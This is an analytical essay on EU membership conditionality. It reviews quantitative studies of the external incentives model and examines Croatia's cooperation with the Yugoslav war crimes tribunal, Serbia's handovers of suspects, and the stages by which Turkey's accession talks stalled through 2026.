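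The estimated effect of three points is the difference between a dictatorship and a fairly free country. It is probably too large, because it comes from comparing countries with one another, and Poland differed from Syria in many ways besides its relations with the EU. When Schimmelfennig and Scholtz compared each country only with itself at other times, the effect of a credible membership offer fell to about 1.2 points. It remained statistically significant, while the effects of income and life expectancy did not. This counts against modernisation as the whole explanation, but not very strongly, because income changes slowly and a comparison over 13 years could easily miss its effect.

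The same results give surprisingly little support to the idea that credibility is decisive. A membership offer with low credibility had nearly as large an effect as one with high credibility, with a gap of about 0.15 points in both estimates. The gap was wider in some other versions of the analysis, and when the outcome was civil liberties instead of political rights, only the highly credible offer had a significant effect.

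Börzel and Schimmelfennig (2016), in *Coming Together or Drifting Apart?*, found stronger evidence that credibility matters. They studied formerly communist countries, Cyprus, Malta and Turkey up to 2012, comparing each country only with itself over time. They measured governance with the World Bank's indicators, which combine surveys with assessments by companies, campaign groups and public bodies. Compared with a low-credibility partnership, a credible offer of membership raised a country's average score by about a fifth of the range among the countries studied, roughly the gap between Albania and Croatia in 2014. A credible offer also had a significantly larger effect than a doubtful one.

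The effect was also larger for government effectiveness than for democracy, as one would expect if governments are less willing to adopt reforms that threaten their hold on power. A government can usually train its tax inspectors without endangering itself, but free media and independent judges may help remove it from office.

Comparing a country with itself controls for anything that stays the same, such as its geography or its history under an empire, but not for a new reformist government that both improves the country and persuades the EU to make an offer. Börzel and Schimmelfennig acknowledge that the EU may have offered membership only to countries it expected to improve. They also report that most of the ten central and eastern European countries were already fairly democratic by 1993, when the EU first offered them membership, and that their democracy scores then changed little until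 talks began. The clearer gains were in Estonia, Latvia, Slovakia and Romania, which had started well below the others.

The EU's influence was therefore probably greatest in countries where the outcome was in doubt. Hungary and Poland might have become democracies in the 1990s without any offer of membership. It is much harder to believe that, without the offer, Latvia would have changed its citizenship law when it did.

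Researchers have to judge for themselves how credible each offer was, which is a weak point in all the tests. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier concede in the published version of their review, *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (2019), that the model's conditions are highly abstract and need to be specified for each context. If a researcher waits until a country has stopped reforming to decide that the promise was weak, the model will appear right whatever happens.

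Comparing chapters within one country avoids some of this problem, because the chance of joining is the same for every chapter at any given time. A master's thesis on the Western Balkans (Bos 2024) compares chapter 15, on energy, with chapter 23, on the judiciary. But the large statistical studies all end before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which changed the EU's reasons for wanting new members.

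### Near and distant rewards

Parkhouse (2014) points out in *Does Speed Matter* that researchers have paid less attention to how soon the reward comes than to how large it is. One reason is that the eastern European candidates mostly expected to join at about the same time, so there was little variation to study.

In *The temporal dimension of the credibility of EU conditionality*, Böhmelt and Freyburg (2013) examined at which stage of the accession process candidates complied most with EU law. They measured compliance from 1998 to 2009 using the Commission's reports, and assigned each country a probability of joining that rose from 0 to 1 as it moved through the process. Their statistical method did not assume that compliance would rise or fall steadily. They found that candidates had a strong incentive to comply before accession, but this incentive fell substantially at or shortly before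 entry.

Governments make less effort when the reward is close, and the inequality suggests a reason. A year before entry, p might be 0.95, but q might be 0.7 because the EU has already invested so much. Complying with one more condition would then be worth about 22, compared with 41 in the earlier example, even though the wait is four years shorter. The Commission evidently sees this risk with Montenegro, since it wants to be able to postpone entry even after the members have signed the treaty.

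The Commission's reports are not an entirely independent measure of compliance. The Commission may become less critical as entry approaches, because a delay would be politically damaging. If so, the late fall in compliance may be larger than Böhmelt and Freyburg measured. The web appendix to their paper, *The Temporal Dimension of the Credibility of EU Conditionality* (2013), describes a further test in which membership prospects and compliance could influence each other. Better prospects affected compliance and better compliance improved prospects, but the late fall remained.

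The EU can also shorten the wait for a reward by offering a smaller one before membership. In 2011 it made clear that Serbia would not advance unless it took part constructively in talks with Kosovo, whose independence Serbia does not recognise. Serbia's government complied, although this did it serious political harm, and the Commission promptly recommended Serbia for candidate status. Trauner (2009) found that the EU's influence on policing, borders and justice in south-eastern Europe remained strong despite doubts about eventual membership, because the EU had developed additional ways to make its conditions credible.

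### Were the conditions applied fairly?

The model assumes that a government that complies will do better than one that does not. The legal scholar Dimitry Kochenov disputes this for the conditions that mattered most, democracy and the rule of law. His *EU Enlargement and the Failure of Conditionality* (2008) examines how the Commission assessed both in the countries that joined in 2004 and 2007. He argues that the Commission had no clear standard and judged similar shortcomings differently from country to country. If he is right, p and q were closer together than EU officials claimed, and some of the reforms that researchers credit to conditionality must have had other causes.

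Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier reach a more favourable conclusion about the Western Balkans. They compared the countries' democracy and governance scores with their progress towards membership and found that the EU had been largely consistent. Croatia, the only one to have joined, had the best scores. Serbia and Montenegro, which were in accession talks, generally came next on democracy, and Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina and Kosovo came last.

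These findings do not necessarily conflict. The EU could put countries in roughly the right order and still make arbitrary judgements about particular courts or laws. Some countries may also have had better scores partly because the EU had let them advance.

Macedonia (now North Macedonia) is an awkward case for the claim that the EU applies conditionality consistently. It applied in 2004, became a candidate in 2005 and changed its laws so quickly that the Commission repeatedly recommended starting accession talks. From 2009 Greece blocked the talks because it objected to the country's name. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier class this as a bilateral dispute rather than inconsistency, but the Macedonian government had met the Commission's conditions and still did not get the talks.

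Macedonia's later behaviour is good evidence for the model. The country adopted EU rules more slowly from 2010, but sped up briefly in 2012 and 2013, when special talks with the Commission seemed likely to overcome the dispute. Modernisation and a gradual change of beliefs do not easily explain such a short rise and fall. During the same years the prime minister, Nikola Gruevski, was bringing more of the state under his party's control, so he probably had more to lose from adopting EU rules as the chance of membership fell.

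A government that complies may pass a law and then fail to apply it. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier noted in 2005 that candidates had often adopted EU rules only superficially. Kelley measured success mainly by legislation, so her results do not show how many residents of Latvia or Estonia later passed the language tests and became citizens. Börzel and Schimmelfennig used governance indicators, which are closer to everyday practice but rely heavily on perceptions. A company or expert may rate a country more highly because they have heard that the EU is about to admit it.

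The evidence that conditionality changes laws is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changes how officials and judges behave. The EU has since made more of its benchmarks depend on results, such as the corruption convictions it required of Montenegro. This makes it harder to comply only on paper, but it also makes the conditions harder for governments to accept, because a minister who would accept a strict anti-corruption law may be less willing to see prosecutors use it.

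## How did Croatia meet its hardest condition?

The EU required Croatia to show "full cooperation" with the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) before it would open accession talks. The United Nations set up the court in The Hague in 1993 to try people for crimes committed in the Yugoslav wars. Croatia had to help a foreign court try generals whom many Croats credited with winning their war of independence.

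That war began in 1991, when Serb rebels took control of large parts of the country. In August 1995 the Croatian army recovered most of this territory in an offensive called Operation Storm. An estimated 200,000 Serb civilians fled, according to Irwin's *Croatia Allowed to Continue EU Talks*. Eurac Research's *Forging new national identities in former Yugoslavia* notes that Croatia's constitution names the "just, legitimate and defensive" war among the historical foundations of the state.

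In June 2001 the tribunal sent Croatia a sealed indictment of Ante Gotovina, a retired general who had held a command in the operation. Someone warned him, and he disappeared. OSCE's *Reaction in Croatia to the arrest of Ante Gotovina* (2005) summarises the charges, which included the murder of at least 150 Serbs and the deportation or displacement of tens of thousands. Prosecutors also alleged that Gotovina and Croatia's late president, Franjo Tuđman, had belonged to a "joint criminal enterprise" to remove the Serb population permanently, so the case threatened the official history of the war as well as Gotovina himself.

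### From postponement to arrest

In December 2004 the European Council set 17 March 2005 as the date for opening talks, provided that Croatia cooperated fully with the tribunal in The Hague. It also wanted Croatia to find the one remaining fugitive and send him there. On 16 March the foreign ministers postponed the talks. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on Croatia* (2005), they adopted the negotiating framework the same day and promised to begin talks once the Council had established that Croatia was cooperating fully.

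A leaked American cable, US Embassy Brussels' *What Next on Croatia's EU Accession Negotiations* (2005), describes the disagreement behind this decision. A clear majority of members, including Britain, France, Germany and Italy, supported the delay, while Austria and six others were ready to start negotiations. The members could not agree on what full cooperation meant, and even the strictest would not say publicly that it required Gotovina's presence in The Hague. They expected to give weight to the opinion of Carla Del Ponte, the tribunal's chief prosecutor, but thought the EU could not "sub-contract" the decision to the tribunal.

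In practice they came close to doing so. In April Del Ponte met EU and Croatian ministers and told the press that Gotovina was still within reach of the Croatian authorities, according to Agence Europe's *No improvement in Croatia according to Carla del Ponte* (2005). Croatia presented an action plan for arresting him. On 7 June she wrote that Croatia was on the road to full cooperation, but she needed three to four months to see whether the plan produced results. The ministers waited, having noted her letter "with satisfaction" in the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions concerning Croatia* (2005).

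On 3 October 2005 Del Ponte told them that Croatia had been cooperating fully "for a few weeks now", as Varendorff (2005) reported in the newspaper *European Voice*. The Council declared the condition met, and talks opened that night. In its *Council conclusions on Croatia*, the Council warned that any later lapse would affect the negotiations and could be grounds for suspending them.

Gotovina was still free, and critics accused Del Ponte of giving in to political pressure. The tribunal later revealed that it had already located him in September with help from the Spanish and Croatian authorities. Spanish police arrested him on Tenerife on 7 December, and he was in The Hague three days later.

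Del Ponte's favourable assessment was therefore based on more than a promise from the Croatian government. It is less clear whether her earlier criticism was fair. Croatia's prime minister, Ivo Sanader, said the arrest proved that his government could not have caught Gotovina, but an arrest in Spain in December does not show where Gotovina was in April.

### The missing artillery documents

The prosecutors accused Gotovina and two other commanders of shelling civilian areas, so in May 2007 they asked for the Croatian artillery's records. The ICTY's *Decision on Prosecution's Application for an Order Pursuant to Rule 54 bis* (2010) recounts what followed. In June 2008 the prosecutors asked the trial judges to order Croatia to produce the records. In September the judges put off ruling on this request and told Croatia to search harder. Croatia had filed 18 reports on its search by June 2010.

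The dispute narrowed to 23 documents that the prosecutors considered essential. By November 2009 Croatia had supplied three of them and part of a fourth, according to a US cable published by Scoop as *Pushing Croatia Forward on ICTY Cooperation and EU*. According to IWPR, a news organisation that covered the trials, the government maintained that most of the records had never existed. Del Ponte's successor, Serge Brammertz, suspected that people had deliberately removed or hidden them (IWPR's *Brammertz Suspects Operation Storm Documents "Hidden"*).

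In early 2009, the Netherlands and several other states refused to open chapter 23, on the judiciary, because of Brammertz's criticism. The Dutch foreign minister explained in *Uitbreiding van de Europese Unie* (Rosenthal 2011) that his country changed its position after Brammertz reported in December 2009 and Croatia created a task force to investigate the missing records. According to EUobserver, Britain, Finland and Belgium had withdrawn their objections two weeks before the Dutch did.

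The Dutch had also changed what they asked for. A foreign ministry spokesman told Irwin that Croatia should hand over the documents "or show they have done real research". The Croatian news site tportal reported that the Dutch wanted the chapter's closing benchmarks to mention the documents. But the benchmark that the European Union (2010) adopted that June required only "full cooperation". The chapter opened on 30 June, twelve days after Brammertz told the UN Security Council that the matter was still unresolved (tportal, *Brammertz says issue of missing artillery logs still outstanding*, 2010).

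In July the trial judges declined to order Croatia to produce the documents, because nobody was sure where they were. According to tportal (2011), Brammertz called Croatia's responses to his office "timely and adequate" in May 2011, though the documents' disappearance remained unexplained. The EU concluded the accession talks the following month. Holding back the chapter had led to a better investigation, as Brammertz acknowledged, but it had produced few of the documents he wanted.

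In April 2011 the tribunal convicted Gotovina and sentenced him to 24 years in prison. The trial judges relied heavily on shells that landed more than 200 metres from military targets as evidence of unlawful attacks. In November 2012 the appeal judges rejected that reasoning and acquitted him by three votes to two. Croatia joined the EU on 1 July 2013. Neither verdict formally affected accession, because the EU required Croatia to help the tribunal but did not require a conviction.

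### Why the pressure worked in 2005

The EU never defined full cooperation, but in 2005 everyone knew which general the tribunal wanted, and his delivery to The Hague would be public and impossible to fake. The artillery records made a much worse condition. Brammertz could not prove that all of them existed and Croatia could not prove otherwise, so the EU ended up judging how hard Croatia had looked for them.

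Del Ponte, the prosecutor, was useful to the EU because she had her own investigators and evidence. She also helped governments settle their disagreement, since Austria could hardly insist that Croatia was complying while she denied it, nor could Britain easily keep refusing once she was satisfied.

But a prosecutor is a party to a case. Del Ponte wanted Gotovina put on trial, and Brammertz wanted documents that might help convict him. The judges, who had no such interest, did not grant the order Brammertz had requested. By then, several member states had held up a negotiating chapter for about a year, largely because of his reports. A club that relies on an outsider to assess compliance needs to consider what other interests that outsider has.

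Croatia also knew that it could have its reward within months. The EU postponed the talks one day before they were due to open, and Croatia presented its action plan within six weeks. In the terms of the external incentives model, the reward was near and the EU had just shown that its threat was credible. The timing suggests that these incentives worked, but Croatia had help finding Gotovina. He was also in Spain, so Sanader never had to send Croatian police to arrest him, which would probably have done the government more political damage at home.

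### The same condition in Serbia

Serbia had to satisfy the same tribunal, but many more of the wanted men were Serbs, and parts of the army and security services protected them. In March 2003 members of the security services murdered the prime minister, Zoran Djindjić, in an operation they called "Stop The Hague". In Croatia, the largest protest after Gotovina's arrest drew about 50,000 people in Split and was peaceful.

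Pawelec and Grimm, in *Does National Identity Matter?* (2014), compared the dates on which, between 2000 and 2011, Serbia gave up suspects with the dates of foreign rewards. Serbia arrested its former president, Slobodan Milošević, one day after an American deadline for certifying $100 million in aid. It sent him to The Hague the day before a donors' conference that led to pledges of $1.3 billion. In January 2005 a general surrendered three days after the EU's enlargement commissioner arrived in Belgrade, while the Commission was considering whether Serbia was ready to negotiate an association agreement.

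Pawelec and Grimm conclude that membership itself was too distant to have much effect, but that aid and trade agreements could produce arrests. Serbia faced so many deadlines during those eleven years that some arrests would have fallen near one by chance. Still, the pattern continued to the end. Serbia arrested Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb wartime commander, on 26 May 2011, eleven days before Brammertz was due to address the Security Council. According to leaks, Brammertz planned to criticise Serbia sharply for failing to catch Mladić, and Serbia could have lost its chance of candidate status as a result.

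The EU was also less consistent with Serbia. It agreed to resume talks on the association agreement in 2007 without full cooperation, partly because some members wanted to soften Serbia's reaction to Kosovo's coming independence. In April 2008 it signed the agreement to help pro-European parties win an election, although Mladić was still free. Those parties won, and Serbia arrested the former Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić that July. The EU gave Serbia part of the reward early, but doing so may have helped elect a government that found it easier to comply.

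Croatia's case may even have weakened the pressure on Serbia. Pawelec and Grimm count the opening of Croatia's talks in October 2005, while Gotovina was still at large, as one of several decisions that damaged the EU's credibility. Serbia stopped cooperating around that time. Del Ponte had good reason for her assessment, but she could hardly reveal before Gotovina's arrest that investigators had located him, so to the Serbian government the EU must have seemed to be relaxing its rule.

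### Can national identity block compliance?

Tina Freyburg and Solveig Richter argue in *National Identity Matters* (2010) that a government first considers whether an EU condition is compatible with the nation's idea of itself, and weighs costs and benefits only if it is. Otherwise the government will refuse or comply inconsistently, whatever the reward, until the national identity changes. Their example is Croatia's prosecution of war crimes, where they think the EU only partly succeeded.

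Serbia's record counts against the strong version of this claim. In a 2009 poll, 64 per cent of respondents opposed handing over Mladić. When the government arrested him two years later, 40 per cent still called him a national hero. President Boris Tadić justified the arrest as important for joining the EU and made no moral case for it. Pawelec and Grimm accept that identity may help explain why Serbia delayed for so long, but it cannot explain why Serbia eventually complied. Ana Jese Perkovic similarly thinks Croatia's political leaders cooperated because the benefits of European integration outweighed the drawbacks of meeting an unpopular condition.

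Croatia's case is less decisive than it looks, because Spain made the arrest. Freyburg and Richter could also point to Croatia's poor record on war crimes trials. By 2005 its courts had convicted only a handful of people for crimes against Croatian Serbs, according to Amnesty International's *Croatia*. The EU made impartial war crimes trials a closing benchmark in 2010. In March 2011, less than four months before the talks ended, the Commission still found that Croatia's strategy for these cases lacked clear priorities, a timetable and concrete actions, as Rosenthal reported to the Dutch parliament.

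National identity could explain that record, but so could political self-interest. Hundreds of local investigations would have angered police officers, veterans and voters, and no single trial would have satisfied the EU as visibly as Gotovina's transfer did. Offending national identity usually loses a government votes, so the two theories often predict the same behaviour. They differ clearly only if a government refuses an offer that would have benefited it politically, and researchers can rarely establish that the offer would have done so.

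### Did cooperation change beliefs about the war?

Critics such as the political scientist Jelena Subotić regard much of the cooperation as tactical. She argues that governments handed over suspects in return for aid and progress towards membership, but did not ask their citizens to reconsider what their own side had done.

Serbian polls support her argument. Soon after Djindjić's murder in 2003, the Belgrade Centre for Human Rights found that 15 per cent of respondents hoped cooperation would achieve justice, while 70 per cent supported it for practical reasons such as joining the international community. In 2009 the share who hoped for justice was still 15 per cent. More people had heard of atrocities by Serb forces than in earlier surveys, but fewer believed the reports.

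The evidence from Croatia is harder to interpret. In polls that the OSCE cited after Gotovina's arrest, almost 64 per cent of respondents thought him innocent, and more than twice as many called the arrest bad for Croatia as called it good. Appeal judges eventually acquitted him too, so the polls are weak evidence that Croatians refused to face the past. The acquittal concerned the generals' responsibility and did not clear Croatian forces of killing civilians. The weak record of domestic trials is better evidence for the critics, because those cases also concerned crimes by ordinary soldiers.

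Sanader had made it easy for voters to accept the arrest without changing their minds about the war. He told parliament that every accused person must face the court, promised state help in establishing "the truth", and repeated that the war had been defensive, just and legitimate. This probably made cooperating less politically damaging. It also let Croatia satisfy the tribunal while its government went on describing the war much as before.

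## Why did Turkey's accession stall?

The EU opened accession talks with Turkey and Croatia on the same night in October 2005. Croatia joined less than eight years later. Turkey has opened 16 chapters and provisionally closed one, and its talks have been at a standstill since 2018.

Turkey had already waited a long time by 2005. In 1963 it signed an association agreement with the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner. The agreement provided for a customs union and a later review of whether Turkey could join. Turkey applied in April 1987, and the Commission advised against opening talks two years later. The customs union took effect at the end of 1995. In 1997 EU leaders left Turkey off their list of candidates, and Turkey broke off political dialogue with the EU. EU leaders accepted Turkey as a candidate in December 1999, after its relations with Greece had improved.

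### The reforms of 2001 to 2004

A coalition under Bülent Ecevit began the reforms. In October 2001 parliament passed 34 amendments to the constitution, one of which lifted a ban on publishing in "prohibited" languages such as Kurdish. In August 2002 it abolished the death penalty in peacetime and legalised broadcasts and private lessons in Kurdish. Abolishing the death penalty was politically difficult because it spared Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of the Kurdish armed group PKK, who was under sentence of death. The nationalist party in the coalition voted against abolition.

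That December, EU leaders promised to decide within two years whether Turkey met the political criteria, and to open talks without delay if it did. *Turkey and the European Union in 2005* (2006) credits even this limited timetable with speeding up reform, especially on the army and minority rights. By then the Justice and Development Party (AKP), led by Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, had won power. In summer 2003 it reduced the National Security Council, through which generals had supervised elected governments, to an advisory body. In May 2004 parliament abolished the state security courts, which tried political offences, and gave human rights treaties precedence over ordinary laws.

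A new penal code followed in September 2004. The AKP wanted it to make adultery a crime, and the Commission objected. Erdoğan gave way on a visit to Brussels, parliament passed the code three days later without the clause, and within two weeks the Commission recommended opening accession talks.

Another article of the same code made it a crime to insult "Turkishness", and in 2005 prosecutors charged the novelist Orhan Pamuk under it. The EU objected to this too, but the government did not amend the article until April 2008, and then only narrowed it. The government had dropped the adultery clause within days when a decision on talks was imminent, but a comparable change took almost three years once the talks had begun.

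Freedom House's ratings show a similar pattern over a longer period. The scales run from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free).

| Year | Event | Political rights | Civil liberties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Turkey becomes a candidate | 4 | 5 |
| 2001 | First constitutional reforms | 4 | 5 |
| 2002 | Parliament abolishes the death penalty in peacetime | 3 | 4 |
| 2004 | New penal code; the EU sets a date for talks | 3 | 3 |
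| 2006 | The EU freezes eight chapters | 3 | 3 |
| 2009 | Cyprus blocks six more chapters | 3 | 3 |
| 2012 | Mass trials of officers, journalists and Kurdish activists | 3 | 4 |
| 2016 | Migration deal in March; attempted coup in July | 4 | 5 |
| 2017 | A referendum expands the president's powers | 5 | 6 |
| 2018 | The Council declares the talks at a standstill | 5 | 6 |

Turkey's improvement ended around 2005, when the talks began, but its decline started only after about 2012. An explanation of the stall has to account for both changes. The World Bank's indicators are broadly consistent with this timing. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier note that Turkey scored better on democracy in 2005 than any Western Balkan country except Croatia, and then lost ground. Its government remained more effective than those of the Western Balkan candidates, so a general collapse of the state cannot explain the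 decline.

### Cyprus and the blocked chapters

Cyprus has been divided since 1974, when Turkey invaded the north after a coup that Greece's military government had backed. In April 2004 Turkish Cypriots voted for a United Nations plan to reunite the island, but Greek Cypriots voted against it, and Cyprus joined the EU a week later still divided.

Turkey then had to extend its customs union to the new members, including Cyprus, whose government it did not recognise. It signed the necessary protocol in July 2005 but refused to open its ports and airports to Cypriot traffic. Turkish leaders argued that the EU had promised to end the economic isolation of Turkish Cypriots and had not done so. In December 2006 the Council froze eight chapters connected with the customs union, including free movement of goods, transport and agriculture. It also decided not to provisionally close any more chapters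 until Turkey applied the protocol in full. Only the science and research chapter had been provisionally closed by then.

In 2007 France, under its new president Nicolas Sarkozy, blocked five chapters that it considered directly linked to membership, one of which was already frozen. Cyprus blocked six more in 2009. These included the rule-of-law chapters, 23 and 24, so the EU could not set Turkey the kind of detailed benchmarks it later gave Montenegro. France later lifted its block on three of the five chapters, which opened between 2013 and 2016.

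The government had been reforming less for more than a year before the freeze, so the freeze could not have caused the first slowdown. It did make recovery harder, because Turkey could open chapters but not close them. Turkey also did not meet the opening benchmarks for public procurement, competition and social policy, even though no member state was blocking those chapters. A government that uses public contracts to reward its supporters has a reason to avoid EU procurement rules, but Turkey also had little reason to accept them for a chapter it could not close.

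The Commission found in November 2026 that Turkey had still not fully applied the protocol, according to *Ράπισμα της Κομισιόν στην Τουρκία* (2026) in the Cypriot newspaper Politis. Turkey still refuses to recognise Cyprus and supports a two-state solution for the island.

### Did the EU's promise stop being credible?

The European Union (2005) adopted a negotiating framework for Turkey that named accession as the shared objective but called the talks "an open-ended process, the outcome of which cannot be guaranteed beforehand". European Voice (2005) reported that France had asked for the framework to say the talks were open-ended, and that Austria wanted to add the option of a "privileged partnership" short of membership. Austria held out until the last day. The final text left the partnership out, and Turkey's foreign minister, Abdullah Gül, said the prospect of full membership was "very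 clear" (DW's *EU Trumpets New Era in Talks With Turkey* (2005)).

Chatham House, a research institute in London, interpreted the phrase "open-ended" as deliberately ambiguous and intended partly to calm the European public. Croatia joined the EU even though its framework contained almost the same sentence, which is evidence against the view, often repeated, that the EU's promise lost its value when it used this phrase for Turkey. The phrase is also literally true of any accession talks, since a candidate may fail to meet the conditions.

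Turkey had stronger reasons to doubt that the EU would admit it as a full member. Its negotiating framework allowed for permanent exceptions to the normal rights of membership, and PBS (2004) reported that these might include permanent limits on Turkish workers moving to western Europe. Austria and France announced that they would hold referendums on Turkey's accession. In 2005, France amended its constitution to require referendums on enlargements after Croatia's, and it did not allow a parliamentary vote instead until 2008. Angela Merkel, who became German chancellor in November 2005, preferred a privileged partnership, and Nicolas Sarkozy opposed membership outright.

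These commitments damaged the promise in a way the general wording did not, because a Turkish government could change a law to satisfy the Commission but could do little about an Austrian referendum. In EU surveys between 2005 and 2010, 55 to 59 per cent of respondents opposed Turkish membership, and Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier report that a majority opposed it whether or not Turkey met the conditions. In terms of the external incentives model, complying no longer did much to raise Turkey's chance of entry.

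The timing fits fairly well, since reform slowed in the same period as the doubts grew, between December 2004 and the autumn of 2005. The Elcano Royal Institute in Madrid thought that the French and Dutch votes against the proposed EU constitution in the spring of 2005 had hardened the mood against Turkey.

The cause is hard to isolate because Turkey also received its nearest reward, the start of talks, in October 2005. Until then it had been working towards something a year or two away. The next large reward was membership itself, and the EU expected negotiations to take 10 to 15 years. A longer wait can be enough to stop a government complying, so Turkey might have slowed down even if it had fully trusted the EU.

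Croatia is only a partial control because, although it kept reforming after its talks opened, it expected a shorter wait and faced much less opposition to its membership. In Turkey's case, doubt and delay probably reinforced each other, because a promise is hard to believe when it depends on voters and leaders fifteen years later.

### The governing party's interests

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier also attribute the early reforms to the AKP's own interests. The party grew out of political Islam, and Turkey's generals and senior judges saw themselves as guardians of the secular state that Kemal Atatürk founded. Courts had banned the AKP's predecessors and jailed Erdoğan in 1999. EU demands for civilian control of the army and freer political parties therefore protected the AKP from its enemies, and meeting some of them probably benefited the party even without the reward of EU membership.

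The AKP's need for protection cannot fully explain the reforms, since Ecevit's coalition had abolished the death penalty before the AKP took office. It is also a poor explanation for the slowdown in 2005, because the party still needed protection then. The army threatened to intervene over the choice of president in 2007, and a year later the Constitutional Court came within one vote of banning the party.

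The party's interests explain the later reversal much better. By 2010 the AKP had largely subdued the army, and a referendum that year changed how Turkey chose its senior judges. The Commission welcomed many of the changes. In December 2013 prosecutors opened corruption investigations that reached ministers' families. The government removed police officers and prosecutors from their posts and took more control over judicial appointments. The AKP had once benefited from limits on the old establishment, but an independent judiciary could now help remove it from office.

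After the attempted coup of July 2016, the government had still more to lose by meeting the EU's conditions. Under the state of emergency that followed, it dismissed more than 100,000 public employees. The 2017 referendum then replaced the parliamentary system with a presidential one, giving broad powers to Erdoğan, who was already president. By then, a firm date for membership would probably not have persuaded him to accept free courts and a free press.

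### Size, identity and Turkey's turn away

Opponents of Turkish membership also had objections that no reform could meet. According to PBS, critics in 2004 considered Turkey too populous, too poor and too culturally different to integrate. It had about 70 million people, so it would have been the largest member after Germany, with a corresponding share of votes and a large claim on EU funds. Some opponents were more concerned that most Turks are Muslim.

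Turkey was already large and mostly Muslim in 1999, when EU leaders made it a candidate, so size and identity cannot directly explain why reform sped up and then slowed. They do help to explain why the promise of membership weakened when it did. Candidate status committed European politicians to little, but opening talks made them answer to their voters for the real possibility of admitting a large, unpopular applicant.

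Turkey's turn away from the EU mostly came later. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier describe a growing belief in Turkey after 2005 that the EU applied double standards, and a foreign policy less focused on Europe. Some reform continued where it suited the government or where officials worked closely with EU counterparts, as on asylum. By 2025 Turkey aligned with only 4 per cent of the EU's foreign policy positions, according to the European Parliament's resolution *2025 Commission report on Türkiye*, adopted in June 2026. That is by far the lowest share of any candidate, though Parliament acknowledges that the figure excludes some forms of cooperation.

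Turkey's accession appears to have stalled in two stages. Around 2005, membership became more distant and less certain, and reform slowed. After about 2010, the AKP had less to gain from EU rules and more to lose, and it began to reverse the reforms. The first stage may have contributed to the second, since a government that still expected to join would have had a reason to keep the reforms. But several years passed between the two stages, which makes it hard to hold the EU mainly responsible for what Turkey's government did after 2012.

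### The migration deal of 2016

In 2015 more than 850,000 people, many of them Syrian refugees, crossed the sea from Turkey to Greece. The member states could not agree on how to share responsibility for them, so they asked Turkey to stop the crossings.

Saatçioğlu (2018), in *Rising Illiberalism in the European Periphery*, sets out the terms of the EU's migration deal with Turkey. In November 2015 the EU offered €3 billion for refugees in Turkey, progress in the accession talks, regular summits and a path to visa-free travel. In March 2016 it offered up to €3 billion more and brought the target date for visa-free travel forward to June. Greece would return all new irregular migrants who reached its islands from Turkey, and for each Syrian it sent back, the EU would take another Syrian directly from Turkey.

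The Commission waited until after Turkey's parliamentary election of November 2015 to report "significant backsliding" in the country's democracy. Even so, the EU opened the negotiating chapter on economic and monetary policy in December and the one on the budget the following June. Turkey was now advancing towards membership, at least on paper, because it was controlling migration. Saatçioğlu describes this as a shift from a relationship based on rules to a strategic partnership, in which the EU played down political values to secure cooperation.

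Visa-free travel, one part of the bargain, still depended on reform. Turkey had to meet 72 benchmarks, and it refused to narrow its anti-terrorism law as the EU required. The EU therefore withheld visa-free travel, but this did not persuade Turkey to change the law.

The deal also made it easier for Turkey to threaten the EU, which had previously been able to criticise Turkey at little risk to itself. According to a leaked record that Saatçioğlu quotes, Erdoğan told EU leaders that "we can open the doors to Greece and Bulgaria anytime". In February 2020 his government stopped holding migrants back, and thousands gathered at the Greek border.

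Turkey had the stronger position on migration, but the EU kept some leverage because it had the stronger position on trade. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier point out that the EU accounted for more than 40 per cent of Turkey's trade, while Turkey accounted for a little over 4 per cent of the EU's. The EU also became stricter once fewer migrants were crossing into it. Saatçioğlu dates a de facto freeze of the talks to December 2016, and in June 2018 the Council ruled out opening or closing any more chapters or modernising the customs union.

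By then, however, refusing to open chapters was a weak sanction. Saatçioğlu thinks that the EU's inconsistency deepened Turkey's authoritarian turn. This is plausible but hard to show, because the turn began before the deal and the attempted coup came four months after it. The deal more clearly weakened the EU's ability to reverse that turn. Turkey had learned that it could get money and high-level meetings without reforming, and that membership was not the EU's main interest in the relationship.

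### Why neither side has ended the candidacy

In November 2026 the Commission wrote that the gap between Turkey's declared aim of joining the EU and its "backsliding on the fundamental political criteria" had widened further, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkey says EU comments on its rights record, judiciary are 'prejudiced, unfair'* (2026). The causes of the 2018 standstill remained unaddressed. Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, widely seen as the opposition's likely presidential candidate, has been in prison since March 2025. His corruption trial opened a year later, and prosecutors want a sentence of up to 2,430 years (*AB Komisyonu 2026 Türkiye Raporu'nda demokratik gerilemenin sürdüğünü bildirdi*, 2026). In May 2026 a court removed the main opposition party's elected leadership, and riot police stormed the party's headquarters to enforce the ruling.

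Turkey's economic record is much better and was never the main obstacle to accession. The Commission considers the country "well advanced" in establishing a functioning market economy, according to Yeni Şafak's *EU report highlights Türkiye's strategic weight as talks stall* (2026).

The Council could formally suspend the talks, and in 2019 the European Parliament asked it to. By 2026 the Parliament's emphasis had changed, and it supported keeping Turkey's candidate status but ruled out resuming the accession process without progress on democracy and the rule of law. The EU wants Turkey's help with migration and security, and trade between them exceeded €210 billion in 2024. The enlargement commissioner, Marta Kos, also says Turkey's military weight in NATO is a reason to treat it as a strategic partner (*AB'nin 2026 Türkiye Raporu, 218 milyar avroluk ticaret hacmine dikkat çekti* (2026)).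 Ending the candidacy would put some of this cooperation at risk, and the standstill already prevents Turkey from joining.

Turkey's government has little to gain from withdrawing either. It dismissed the 2026 report as prejudiced and unfair, but in the same statement asked the EU to strengthen Turkey's prospects of membership and modernise the customs union (Yeni Şafak's *Türkiye slams EU's 'prejudiced and unfair' 2026 enlargement report* (2026)). As a candidate, it can present these requests as something the EU owes it. If it withdrew, it could no longer make that argument and would take the blame at home for ending a process that many Turks still support.

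Turkey's opposition wants the EU to do more than preserve the status quo. İmamoğlu has argued from prison for rebuilding relations step by step, and the Kurdish politician Selahattin Demirtaş has called for accession talks to resume because they might prompt democratic reform. The European Parliament wants the reforms first. Which comes first may hardly matter to the present government, since free courts threaten it whatever the EU offers. A future government with less to fear from free courts could respond differently, as Slovakia's did after Mečiar lost power. It could also resume negotiations without reapplying.

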